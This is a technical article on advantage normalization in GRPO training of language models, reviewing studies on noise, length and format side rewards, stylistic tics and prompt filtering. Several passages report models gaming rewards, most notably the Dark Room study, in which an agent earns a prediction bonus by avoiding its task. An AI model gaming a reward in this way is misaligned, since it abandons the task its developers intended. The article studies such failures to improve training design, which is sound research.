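Training on wins instead of averages can favour a strategy with a lower average score. Suppose a cautious style of answer always scores 0.5, while a bold style scores 0.6 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, and the model can't predict which. The bold style averages only 0.42, but it beats the cautious style in 70% of pairs. Dividing by the standard deviation in groups of two therefore makes the bold style more likely, while mean-centred advantages make it less likely. Larger groups preserve more of the relative distances between scores, but dividing still removes the overall scale.

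### Signal, noise and the variance bound

Li, Zhang and colleagues write each score as $r_i = f_i + \eta_i$, where $f_i$ is the answer's true quality and $\eta_i$ is the reward model's error, with variance $\tau^2$. The variance within a group is then about $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and the share that comes from error is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2}.$$

If a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the true quality of the answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2, error accounts for 6% of the variance in rewards. If the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.01, error accounts for 96%.

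Dividing by the standard deviation gives the second prompt more weight relative to the first. With mean-centred advantages, typical values are 0.21 for the first prompt and 0.05 for the second, so the first, which is almost entirely signal, has about four times the influence. After the division, both values are 1, so the prompts have equal influence even though the second is almost entirely error. The percentages of signal and error within each prompt stay the same, because the division rescales both alike.

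How much damage dividing by the standard deviation does depends on the kind of error in the rewards. Random errors push the model in different directions at different steps and partly cancel, so they slow learning without consistently biasing it. Reward models also make systematic errors, such as slightly preferring a certain opening or bulleted lists, which push the model in the same direction at every step. These errors matter most when the sampled answers hardly differ in quality, as when all eight are good or all eight are equally harmful.

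A bound in *RAGEN-2* by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) shows from another side what the division removes. They study agents, models that act over several turns, and a failure they call *template collapse*: the model's reasoning stays varied for any one input but stops depending on which input it is. Their explanation starts from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For an update $g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i v_i$,

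$$\|g\| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}.$$

With mean-centred advantages, which Wang and colleagues assume here, the first factor is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the rewards barely differ, the reward update must be small. The KL penalty and entropy bonus do not shrink with it, so they dominate and reduce the differences in how the model responds to different inputs.

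In GRPO the first factor is $\sigma/(\sigma+\epsilon)$, which is nearly 1 for any spread well above $\epsilon$, so rewards that differ only slightly can still produce a full-size update. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance and measured the gradients. The reward gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. Even prompts with almost no variance had a substantial reward gradient, though it carried almost no useful signal. In groups with almost no variance, dividing by the standard deviation therefore keeps the reward term from fading relative to the KL and entropy terms, but what the reward term adds may be noise.

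Wang and colleagues also trained a three-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with graded rewards, using only one quarter of the prompts at each step. Success was 21.1% with the quarter that had the highest reward variance, and 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0% with the quarters that had successively lower variance. They describe the decline as monotonic, although success rose slightly between the last two. The result suggests that models learn less from low-variance prompts, but the quarters also differ in difficulty, and the experiment did not compare training with and without dividing by the standard deviation.

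In another comparison from the same paper, discarding low-variance prompts raised GRPO's best Sokoban score from 12.1% to 21.1% but did not help Dr. GRPO, whose best score went from 12.1% to 11.7%. This would be expected if dividing by the standard deviation had magnified those prompts in GRPO, while mean-centring had already made them harmless in Dr. GRPO. The other three tasks don't show this pattern clearly.

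### Experiments that remove the division

The most direct test with graded rewards comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight answers per prompt and scores from a reward model. They did this for ordinary GRPO and for two variants that multiply the score by a measure of how different an answer is from the others in its group. One variant measures difference by word sequences, the other by meaning. Another model, GPT-4o, then judged the trained models' answers against those of a fixed competitor:

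| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | Without | ArenaHard creative writing, with division | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Removing the division improved five of the six results, and the one decline is well within the margin of error. It also made the answers more varied in all three cases. The agreement across rewards is more convincing than any single row, because each row compares only two training runs and the ArenaHard margins of error are about ±4 points.

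However, the experiment does not prove that noise is the reason. Leaving out the division also changes the overall size of the advantages, and therefore the strength of the rewards relative to the KL anchor, which these runs used. Dividing by a batch-level standard deviation would have kept the overall size steady while preserving the differences between prompts, but the comparison did not include such a run.

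Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, tested dividing by the standard deviation on mathematics problems, using Qwen3 models of four and eight billion parameters. On 5,000 easy problems, training was more stable and more effective without the division. On 5,000 hard problems, the division made little difference. They explain that the model soon gets nearly all the easy problems right, so the standard deviation becomes very small and dividing by it magnifies the gradients.

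That explanation fits a standard deviation computed over the batch better than one computed over each group, as in GRPO. With 0/1 rewards and their groups of eight, a mixed group's standard deviation is at least 0.33, however easy the data, while a batch in which 99% of answers are right has a standard deviation of 0.10. According to the caption of their figure, they removed the standard deviation from batch-level normalization, although the formula in the text subtracts the group's mean. The experiment is therefore better evidence against dividing by the standard deviation of a nearly uniform batch than against GRPO's division. They also report curves without final numbers.

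Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. A well-formatted answer earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct one earned another 0.9. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 0.85 without the division and 0.60 with it. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it was 0.84 without the division and 0.86 with it. Their conclusion that the division "generally hurts final performance" therefore rests on the smaller model.

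Early in training, the smaller model solved nothing, so the rewards in a group were 0 or 0.1, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarged the advantages about 20-fold. The answers then grew much longer than in the run without the division. To find out why, Park and colleagues trained once with only the positive advantages and once with only the negative ones, and the negative ones alone reproduced the growth. Their explanation is that large negative updates lower the probability of every token in a failed answer, including the one that ends the text, so the model keeps writing. The gap in final accuracy is less certain, because small models in the same paper sometimes got stuck collecting only the format reward and sometimes escaped, even without the division.

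### The case for dividing

One reason to divide is that rewards from different sources can have different scales. If a batch mixes programming tasks scored from 0 to 100 with writing tasks scored from 0 to 1, subtracting only the mean leaves the writing tasks with almost no influence. Dividing by each group's standard deviation fixes this without anyone having to know the scales. But the scale depends on the grader rather than the prompt, so dividing each grader's scores by their typical spread over many prompts would also fix it, without inflating the advantages in groups where all answers are about equally good.

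The division also speeds up learning on hard prompts. In Bay and Yearick's simplified model, where each prompt has its own parameter $\theta$ and $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the mean-centred update is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so a prompt that the model rarely solves improves very slowly. Going from 1% to 50% takes 8.1 times as long as going from 50% to 90%. With the division and very large groups, the ratio falls to 3.7. In their simulation, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while Dr. GRPO stalled. But most of this advantage disappears with groups of eight, where the ratio in the same model is 6.8.

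In the same model, dividing by the standard deviation can be seen as adapting the step size. Near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, the success rate is a nearly flat function of $\theta$, and its curvature, $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, is also small, so an optimizer can take longer steps with little risk of overshooting. The variance of the rewards, $p(1-p)$, is small there too, so dividing by its square root lengthens the steps. Common optimizers such as Adam do something similar for each parameter when they divide its gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients. They can't do it for each prompt, because all prompts share the same parameters.

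This argument depends on the link between variance and distance from the goal. With 0/1 rewards, a group with one success in eight has a small standard deviation, but its average reward could still rise by 0.875. In the group with seven scores of 0.90 and one of 0.91, always giving the best answer found would raise the average by less than 0.01. The low variance there means that there is little to gain among these answers, not that progress is slow and needs help.

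The largest result in favour of dividing by the standard deviation comes from *RAGEN-2*. On FrozenLake, a navigation task on slippery ice with a reward only for success or failure, GRPO's best success rate was 70.9% and Dr. GRPO's was 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the two were within a percentage point. Dr. GRPO also omits GRPO's division by answer length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation. With 16 attempts per prompt, dividing by the standard deviation can change the weight of one prompt relative to another by at most a factor of two, which seems too little to explain a gap of 48 points. The overall size of the update is a more likely reason. Without the division, the reward term is two to four times weaker in groups with both successes and failures, while any KL and entropy terms stay the same. If this is the reason, a larger weight on the rewards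 might have closed much of the gap.

Li, Jiang and colleagues provide some evidence for dividing graded rewards by the standard deviation. In one version of their recommender, a title's reward was the share of people answering a request who had named it, so a title named by one person in 40 earned 0.025. When a group had only one hit, dividing by the group's standard deviation gave that title the same advantage whether one person or all 40 had named it. One such run diverged, with its distance from the reference model rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. A different model, trained with an added control on list length, remained stable, and dividing by the group's standard deviation worked better for it than dividing by the batch's. The 40-fold amplification is a worst case, and how often it occurs depends on the data.

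### Mean-centring or a batch-level standard deviation

A third option is to subtract the group's mean but divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains one group with four scores of 0.3 and four of 0.7, and the group with seven scores of 0.90 and one of 0.91. Using the centred rewards to compute the batch's standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Division by | Advantages in the first group | Odd answer in the second group |
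|---|---|---|
| The group's standard deviation | ±1 | +2.65 |
| Nothing | ±0.2 | +0.009 |
| The batch's standard deviation | ±1.41 | +0.06 |

The batch version multiplies all mean-centred advantages by the same number, so it automatically adjusts their overall scale while keeping the proportions between prompts. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that it gave higher accuracy than the group version for both of their base models, on easy and on hard problems, though they again show only curves.

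Some methods also take the mean over the batch, which is a larger change. If the batch's average reward is 0.5, every answer in an all-wrong group then gets a negative advantage. This mostly adds noise, because adding a constant to a prompt's advantages doesn't change the expected update, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't.

Whether to divide by the group's standard deviation matters little when groups have about eight answers and the reward is only a checker's 0/1 verdict. With groups of 64, the choice substantially changes the training objective. A developer then has a reason to divide if the goal is for the model to solve problems it now almost never solves, and a reason not to if the goal is the highest average accuracy.

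For a single reward model's scores, or a verdict combined with small side rewards, subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is the safer default, because it doesn't magnify tiny differences. An existing setup needs new settings after the switch. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the reward term becomes two to three times smaller, so the old KL and entropy weights have two to three times as much relative effect.

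Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch avoids most of that retuning, and it suits rewards whose scale is unknown or drifts during training. However, it can produce very large advantages when almost all the rewards in a batch are the same. When 99% of the answers in a batch are right, a single wrong answer in a group of eight gets an advantage of about −9, compared with −2.65 in GRPO. Setting a minimum value for the denominator, or averaging the standard deviation over many recent batches, prevents this.

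## When small side rewards decide: length, format and stylistic habits

Developers usually intend a side reward to break ties, so that the shorter or better formatted of two equally good answers wins by a little. They therefore give it a small weight, which works in a mixed group. In a uniform group, however, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the side reward count about as much as the main reward does in a mixed group, almost regardless of the side reward's weight.

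### Why the weight cancels

In a group of failures, where each answer earns a common reward $C$ plus a side score $s_i$ times its weight $\lambda$, GRPO's division nearly cancels the weight, as shown earlier. With the small constant $\epsilon$ included, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\sigma_s + \epsilon} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s + \epsilon/\lambda}.$$

Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the same formula for groups in which all answers agree. The weight remains only in the term $\epsilon/\lambda$, which is negligible unless $\lambda$ is tiny. If half of the answers have a side score of 1, the other half have 0, and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$, the advantages are:

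| Weight $\lambda$ | GRPO | Mean-centred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±0.99998 | ±0.05 |
| 0.01 | ±0.9998 | ±0.005 |
| 0.0001 | ±0.98 | ±0.00005 |
| 0.000001 | ±0.33 | ±0.0000005 |

The weight would have to fall to 0.000002 before GRPO's advantages halved.

In a group with four right and four wrong answers, a bonus of 0.01 for brevity raises an answer's advantage by only 0.02. If the answers are all right or all wrong and half of them earn the bonus, it raises their advantage by 100 times as much. A developer who judges the bonus by its effect in mixed groups will therefore badly underestimate its effect in uniform ones.

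Shrinking the weight on one side reward can also let another determine the advantage. If the total includes a penalty $p_i$, so that $R_i = C + \lambda s_i - p_i$, most of the variation comes from the penalty when $\lambda$ is small enough. The advantage then approaches $-(p_i - \bar{p})/\sigma_p$, which pushes the model at full strength to avoid the penalty. The verdict still has no influence because it is the same for every answer.

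The cancellation happens only when the side scores differ. A format reward therefore has no effect in uniform groups once every answer has the right format. Answers almost never have exactly the same length, so a reward that varies smoothly with length keeps producing full-size advantages, even when the longest answer in a group is only a few tokens longer than the shortest.

### The Dark Room study

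For *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang trained Qwen3 language models as household agents in a simulation called ALFWorld. An agent had up to 50 steps to complete a task and earned 10 points for success and none for failure. At every step it also predicted its next observation: its location, whether any objects would be visible, and the state of any container. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent earned $\lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$, the change in this score since the previous step multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ of 0.1.

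Over an episode, these rewards add up to $\lambda(\Phi_T - \Phi_0)$ because the intermediate scores cancel. The sum is at most 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success, so the side reward looks harmless.

In the run with the four-billion-parameter model, success rose to 34.4% by step 25, began to fall around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. By the end, the agent's predictions were perfect, but its episodes ran to the 50-step limit without completing the task. It had learned to keep to predictable situations. Wang's title refers to the "dark room" problem, the puzzle of why an agent that minimizes surprise wouldn't stay in a dark room. The decline reinforced itself because, as successes became rarer, more groups consisted entirely of failures, and in those groups the prediction reward alone determined what the agent learned.

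The models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed, as did runs with groups of 8 and 16 attempts instead of 4. Smaller weights did not help. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were between 7 and 9 across the tenfold range of weights, compared with about 0.1 when Wang left out the division.

Wang then changed one component at a time. The first column of results is the average of the last six checks during training, each on 32 games, and the second comes from a larger test of the final model:

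| Training of the four-billion-parameter model | Last six checks | 140 games |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| The same, with all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
| No division and no prediction reward | 52.6% | 57.9% |

Removing only the division raised success from about zero to 51.6%, strong evidence that the division was necessary for the collapse. Dropping the all-fail groups also prevented the collapse, with 39.6% success. Wang calls this a partial rescue because it is ten points below ordinary GRPO. In the larger test the gap is two points, well within the margin of error, so dropping these groups may have repaired nearly all of the damage. The prediction reward brought no measurable benefit even without the division.

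Removing the division no longer helped once an agent had collapsed. When Wang tried it on one such agent, success stayed at zero in 11 successive checks, as one would expect when every group is all-fail. Gradually reducing the weight to zero worked only when the reduction finished during the early gains, and the agent then ended at 40.1%.

Another run replaced the prediction reward with random rewards of the same variance, which the agent could not influence. The magnified noise reduced success to 23.4%, but did not cause the complete collapse seen with the prediction reward, which the agent could learn to earn.

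This can happen even when the task rewards in a group aren't all equal. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task reward is a matching score between 0 and 1, so strictly all-fail groups don't form. Adding the prediction reward still cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division by the standard deviation restored it to 59.4%. In ALFWorld, dividing by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch also avoided the collapse. Success was 48.4%, compared with 55.2% for the same method without the prediction reward.

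These results come from one author, one family of models and one kind of side reward, and most variants had only one run. Ordinary GRPO varied between 40.7% and 48.6% across three runs, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop to zero is far larger than this variation, and it recurred in a second run of the four-billion-parameter model.

The way Wang's software forms groups also limits how far the numbers apply to other training. It treats every step as a separate sample and computes the mean and standard deviation over all steps of the four attempts, up to 200 values. It never uses an episode's total, so the limit of 0.1 on that total doesn't restrain the advantages. Pooling 200 samples also lets an advantage reach about 14, compared with at most 2.65 in an ordinary group of eight answers. The cancellation applies to both, but ordinary training on single answers may not collapse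 as fast or as completely.

### Tie-breakers among answers that agree

The algebra is the same when every answer is right. Gwak and Ritter studied a method that trains without known solutions by treating the most common answer in a group as correct. Answers that matched it earned +1 and the others −1. To distinguish among the matching answers, they added a side reward of at most 0.05 in either direction, based on how confident the model was or on how its uncertainty changed during the answer.

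This side reward can never lift a minority answer above a majority one. But when all the answers in a group agree, it produces advantages of the usual size, where the original method would produce none. If the unanimous answer is wrong, training strengthens the most confident version of the mistake.

In this experiment the magnification did no obvious harm. After two passes over 30 competition problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 27.5% on four tests with the confidence reward and 27.6% with the uncertainty reward. It averaged 25.5% without a side reward and 26.0% with random side scores. The confidence intervals for the uncertainty reward's gains over both baselines include zero. Training was also very short, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of a side reward over hundreds of steps.

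### Length rewards that shorten too much

Longer training with a length reward has ended worse. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, using GRPO with groups of 16. Right answers earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity. Some runs also applied a length penalty to wrong answers, with a weight of 0.01 to 0.10. Before training, the model got 88.8% on the MATH-500 test and used 5,553 tokens per answer:

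| Weight of the penalty on wrong answers | After 600 steps | After 1,200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0, stable run | 88.0%, 3,937 tokens | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens |
| 0, collapsed run | 80.6%, 1,634 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |
| 0.01 | 76.0%, 1,598 tokens | 65.8%, 901 tokens |
| 0.05 | 83.8%, 1,823 tokens | 61.8%, 991 tokens |
| 0.10 | 87.6%, 2,912 tokens | 66.2%, 1,453 tokens |

All three runs with a penalty on wrong answers collapsed, and the one with the smallest penalty declined first. This fits the cancellation, which gives a weight of 0.01 about the same effect as 0.10 in an all-wrong group. But one of the two runs without a penalty also collapsed, so the penalty can't be the only cause. In Lee and colleagues' wider comparison of methods, all eight with a continuous length signal on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six without it, although the methods differ in other ways.

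It is also unclear which penalty the experiments used. The paper's printed formula penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, which would encourage longer answers, but its analysis assumes the reverse. If the experiments used the printed formula, the shortening must have come from the bonus on right answers.

They attribute the collapse partly to advantages that grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge. Their own calculation for two wrong answers contradicts this, since it gives advantages of +1 and −1 for any difference in length. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$. The problem is that the pressure doesn't fade as the lengths converge. Two answers that differ by five tokens get the same advantages as two that differ by 5,000.

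The bonus on right answers causes the same problem in groups where every answer is right, and its weight of 0.3 cancels there too. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all the answers are right in 44% of groups of 16, and length alone determines the update in those groups. The collapse that occurred without a penalty on wrong answers may have started in such groups.

Lee and colleagues' remedy, ACOER, rewards brevity only in right answers, measures it against a moving average of recent lengths, and lowers the bonus's weight when accuracy falls. Their model kept 88.4% accuracy with 62% fewer tokens. However, because of the cancellation, lowering the weight has almost no effect in all-right groups and reduces the pressure for brevity only in mixed groups.

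### Long right answers with negative advantages

A length reward can turn against right answers even without division by the group's standard deviation. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, describes this in Metis-1.6, a pair of language models built by a single researcher. In groups of 16, a right answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median right answer and 0.5 if it was longer, and a wrong answer earned 0. Vollmer subtracted the group's mean and divided by a scale computed over the whole batch. Before that division, the advantages are:

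| Right answers out of 16 | Group's mean | Short and right | Long and right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.125 | −0.375 |
| 12 | 0.563 | +0.438 | −0.063 | −0.563 |
| 16 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | none |

If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right and half of those are short, the mean is $0.75p$. Long right answers earn 0.5, so their advantage becomes negative when $p$ exceeds 2/3, or from 11 right answers in 16. If long right answers lose $\lambda$ instead of 0.5, the threshold is

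$$p > \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\lambda/2}.$$

A smaller weight does help here. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the threshold is 95%, so only groups with all 16 answers right would exceed it, and the long answers in those groups would get −0.05 instead of −0.25. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would turn both values into −1.

Vollmer's model first improved and then declined. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, its score rose from 35.9% to 43.9% in the first 40 steps and fell to 34.3% by step 78. Between steps 40 and 78, the median answer shrank from 1,122 tokens to 676. On a 33-problem mathematics competition, the model solved 14 problems at step 50 and 8 at step 78. Vollmer attributes the decline to the negative advantages, because more groups had passed the threshold by then. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but this was a single run, and other effects of continued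 training could have contributed.

Vollmer's fix sets the negative advantages of right answers to zero. The reasoning model that prompted the fix had already finished training, and Vollmer did not repeat the run with the fix.

The negative sign is also not an error in the usual sense, because the reward is higher for short right answers. Once few wrong answers remain, the average reward can rise only if probability moves from long right answers to short ones. With the fix, short right answers still gain probability, and long ones still lose some because probabilities must sum to one. The fix slows the shortening but doesn't remove the difference in reward that causes it. A developer who wants no further shortening on easy prompts has to stop rewarding brevity there.

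### Do uniform groups teach stylistic tics?

A stylistic tic is a word or phrase that a model uses far more often than the content calls for. As the previous section explained, a reward model's slight preference for a phrase matters most when the answers hardly differ in quality. Such tics therefore seem most likely to form in uniform groups.

To see how much the division matters, suppose the reward model adds $\delta = 0.01$ to any answer with the phrase, half of the answers contain it, and their scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_f$, independently of the phrase. In a large group, the average advantage of answers with the phrase exceeds that of the others by

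$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_f^2 + \delta^2/4}}.$$

This difference is 0.05 when the scores vary widely ($\sigma_f = 0.2$) and 0.89 when they hardly vary ($\sigma_f = 0.01$), so the division makes the phrase count about 18 times as much among nearly equal answers. With mean-centred advantages, the difference is 0.01 in both cases. Training would still favour the phrase without the division, since the reward model rewards it in every group, but the phrase would matter much less relative to quality.

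OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and that of "gremlin" by 52%. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy", whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in all other responses.

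OpenAI then compared answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The habit spread beyond that personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The habit also spread through the reuse of model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, as well as related tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

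OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it showed the habit without having had that personality. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent, that begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

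Vollmer saw short answers spread in a similar way. In an earlier stage of training, three-quarters of the prompts were formatting and tool-calling tasks, which need only short answers, and none were about science. Yet the model's answers to the science questions in GPQA Diamond became a fifth as long as the released model's, and accuracy was 43.4% instead of 52.0%.

The goblin case is good evidence that a reward can teach a tic and that the tic can spread to prompts where the reward never applied. It is not evidence that uniform groups were responsible. OpenAI doesn't name the algorithm or the normalization, or report how often the other answers to a prompt were equally good. OpenAI compared answers to the same task in its investigation, but that doesn't imply that training compared them in groups. OpenAI also writes that it had unknowingly given "particularly high rewards" for creature metaphors,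 and a large reward can teach a habit without any magnification.

### "Illusory advantages" in image generation

Research on image generation makes the link to the division explicit. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev with a version of GRPO, using groups of eight images. With UnifiedReward as the reward model, the scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, the images became severely oversaturated around step 160.

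They argue that the images in a group get nearly identical scores and that the division magnifies the differences into what they call *illusory advantages*, as it did earlier with the scores of 0.90 and 0.91. In support, they note that HPSv2's scores were closer together within groups than UnifiedReward's, and that the images deteriorated sooner with HPSv2.

To test the explanation, they kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it outscored. The drift toward dark images became much weaker, and a score for how well images matched their prompts rose from 63.6 to 64.3. They conclude that the win rates avoided the illusory advantages by spreading the rewards out.

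However, win rates magnify trivial differences in every group. If eight images have different scores, their win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. GRPO still divides by the standard deviation, which is then always 0.33, so the best image gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, whether their scores differ by 0.001 or by a wide margin. Most of the drift went away even though this magnification remained, which is evidence against the proposed explanation. The benefit of win rates must come from something else, perhaps from limiting how far a single outlier can stand out.

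A simpler cause would be a reward model that scores dark images higher. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing parts of images, found that reward models have consistent biases in brightness, composition and colour. PickScore, for example, gives higher scores to images with dim lighting and muted colours. Averaging the preferences of several reward models gave better results and made the biases harder to exploit. A consistent bias would shift images in the same direction with or without the division, although the division could speed up the shift.

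Wang, Li and colleagues never trained without the division, so they can't separate the two causes. They also judged the drift mainly by looking at examples. Three independent measures of image quality were higher after training with UnifiedReward than before.

### An experiment that would decide

In the closest existing test, the comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues described in the previous section, removing the division made a language model's answers more varied. Fewer tics could explain that result, but so could many other changes, and the researchers did not count particular phrases or separate the groups by verdict.

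A direct test would plant a tic whose reward is known. The developer would choose a harmless marker word that already appears in perhaps 10% to 20% of the model's answers, because training can't reinforce a word that never occurs in the samples. A checker would supply the verdict, 0 or 1, and the marker would earn a small bonus on top. Several training runs would then use the same model, prompts, number of samples and bonus, and differ only in how they compute the advantages:

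| Computation of the advantages | Expected growth of the marker if the weight cancels |
|---|---|
| Division by the group's standard deviation | About the same for bonuses of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 |
| Mean-centring only | Roughly proportional to the bonus |
| Mean-centring, then one fixed factor for all groups | Roughly proportional to the bonus |

The fixed factor would give the advantages the same overall size as in GRPO. Without it, the marker might grow more slowly only because all learning had slowed down.

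At every step, the developer would sort the groups into all right, all wrong and mixed, and record how much the advantages in each category favour answers with the marker. With a bonus of 0.01 and the marker in half of the answers, the algebra implies that the marker raises an answer's advantage by 2 in a uniform group (all right or all wrong) and by 0.02 to 0.03 in a mixed one. Even if only one group in 20 were uniform, those groups would supply about four-fifths of the total push towards the marker.

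Such a count describes the updates but doesn't prove that they caused the habit, since updates from mixed groups could also change the marker's frequency indirectly. The developer could test this with two more runs, one giving the bonus only in uniform groups and the other only in mixed groups. If the habit comes from uniform groups, the first run should reproduce most of its growth and the second very little. The developer would measure the marker on new prompts, including some of a kind that never received the bonus, to see whether the habit spreads as the goblins did.

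Gwak and Ritter suggest a control that fits here. The developer would randomly shuffle the bonuses within each group of answers that have the same verdict. Each group would keep exactly the same set of advantages, but they would no longer depend on the marker. If the marker still became more common, the bonus would not be the cause.

Each version would need several runs, because the outcome varied so much between Lee and colleagues' two runs with the same reward. A second stage could replace the planted bonus with an ordinary reward model and count phrases that it is known to score highly. That would show whether the effect is large enough to matter when the preference is weaker, less consistent and mixed with real differences in quality.

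## Filtering prompts by difficulty

When every answer in a group gets the same verdict, the model learns nothing about the verdict from that group, but it may still learn from a side reward at full strength. To avoid training on such groups, a trainer can remove prompts before training, skip them before sampling, or discard their groups after sampling. Later decisions are more accurate but take more computation, because only a finished group shows for certain whether its verdicts differ.

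### Before training: measured success rates

*Difficulty filtering* usually starts with a model attempting every prompt several times. For its image-reading agent, *Act Wisely* (2026) sampled eight answers per prompt and kept only prompts with at least one success and one failure. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) sampled 16 answers per prompt and kept prompts with a success rate between 10% and 90%, or 2 to 14 right answers.

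So few attempts measure a success rate only roughly. The binomial distribution gives the chance that a prompt passes each filter:

| True success rate | Mixed result in 8 attempts | 2 to 14 right in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57.0% | 48.5% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 33.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | 1.1% |

The 16-attempt filter discards about half of the prompts that the model solves 90% of the time, even though 57% of their groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones.

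The difficulty measurements also go out of date. Nanbeige's developers repeat them before every stage of reinforcement learning, using the model from the previous stage, because training in one subject can make problems in another subject trivial.

Some developers measure difficulty with a model other than the one being trained. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of tasks for agents that operate a computer, used a teacher model to attempt each task. It dropped 1,278 tasks that the teacher never solved or that scored trivially on the first trial, and kept 32,112. A weaker model in training may still fail every attempt at a task that the teacher sometimes solves.

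*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) has a weak and a strong model attempt each prompt 16 times. It drops prompts that the weak model solves at least 15 times. It also drops those that the strong model solves at least 75% of the time if its lead over the weak model is at most 6 successes. This removes a prompt that the weak model solves 10 times and the strong one 14 times, even though about 98% of its groups of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones if the model in training performs like the weak one. However, comparing two models can also help reveal wrong answer keys. The paper traces some odd patterns of success rates to such keys, which the weak model may have memorized.

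*Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026), a report on a model for business use, describes a one-sided filter that keeps only problems that are difficult for the model after supervised fine-tuning.

None of these rules exempts any category of prompts. Most apply to mathematics, science or computer tasks with checkable answers, so their developers had little reason to make exceptions. But Nanbeige's rule covers every stage of its training, which also aims to align the model with human preferences. In a dataset with harmful requests, a rule like this would remove most of the requests that the model already refuses reliably.

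### Before sampling: predicting which groups will be mixed

During training, the rewards from earlier groups show which prompts have recently been too easy or too hard. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) describes GRESO, a 2025 method by Zheng and colleagues that uses this history to skip prompts before the model answers them. *Prompt replay* (2026) takes two principles from GRESO, selecting prompts during training and spending no extra computation on estimating their difficulty.

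Skipping prompts saves time, but it may not produce a better model. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025), in *LSPO*, write that GRESO gives a significant speedup but does not improve final performance. *Prompt replay* stores prompts that gave a strong signal and reuses them later. Its model's accuracy rose faster than the baseline's but levelled off at about the same value.

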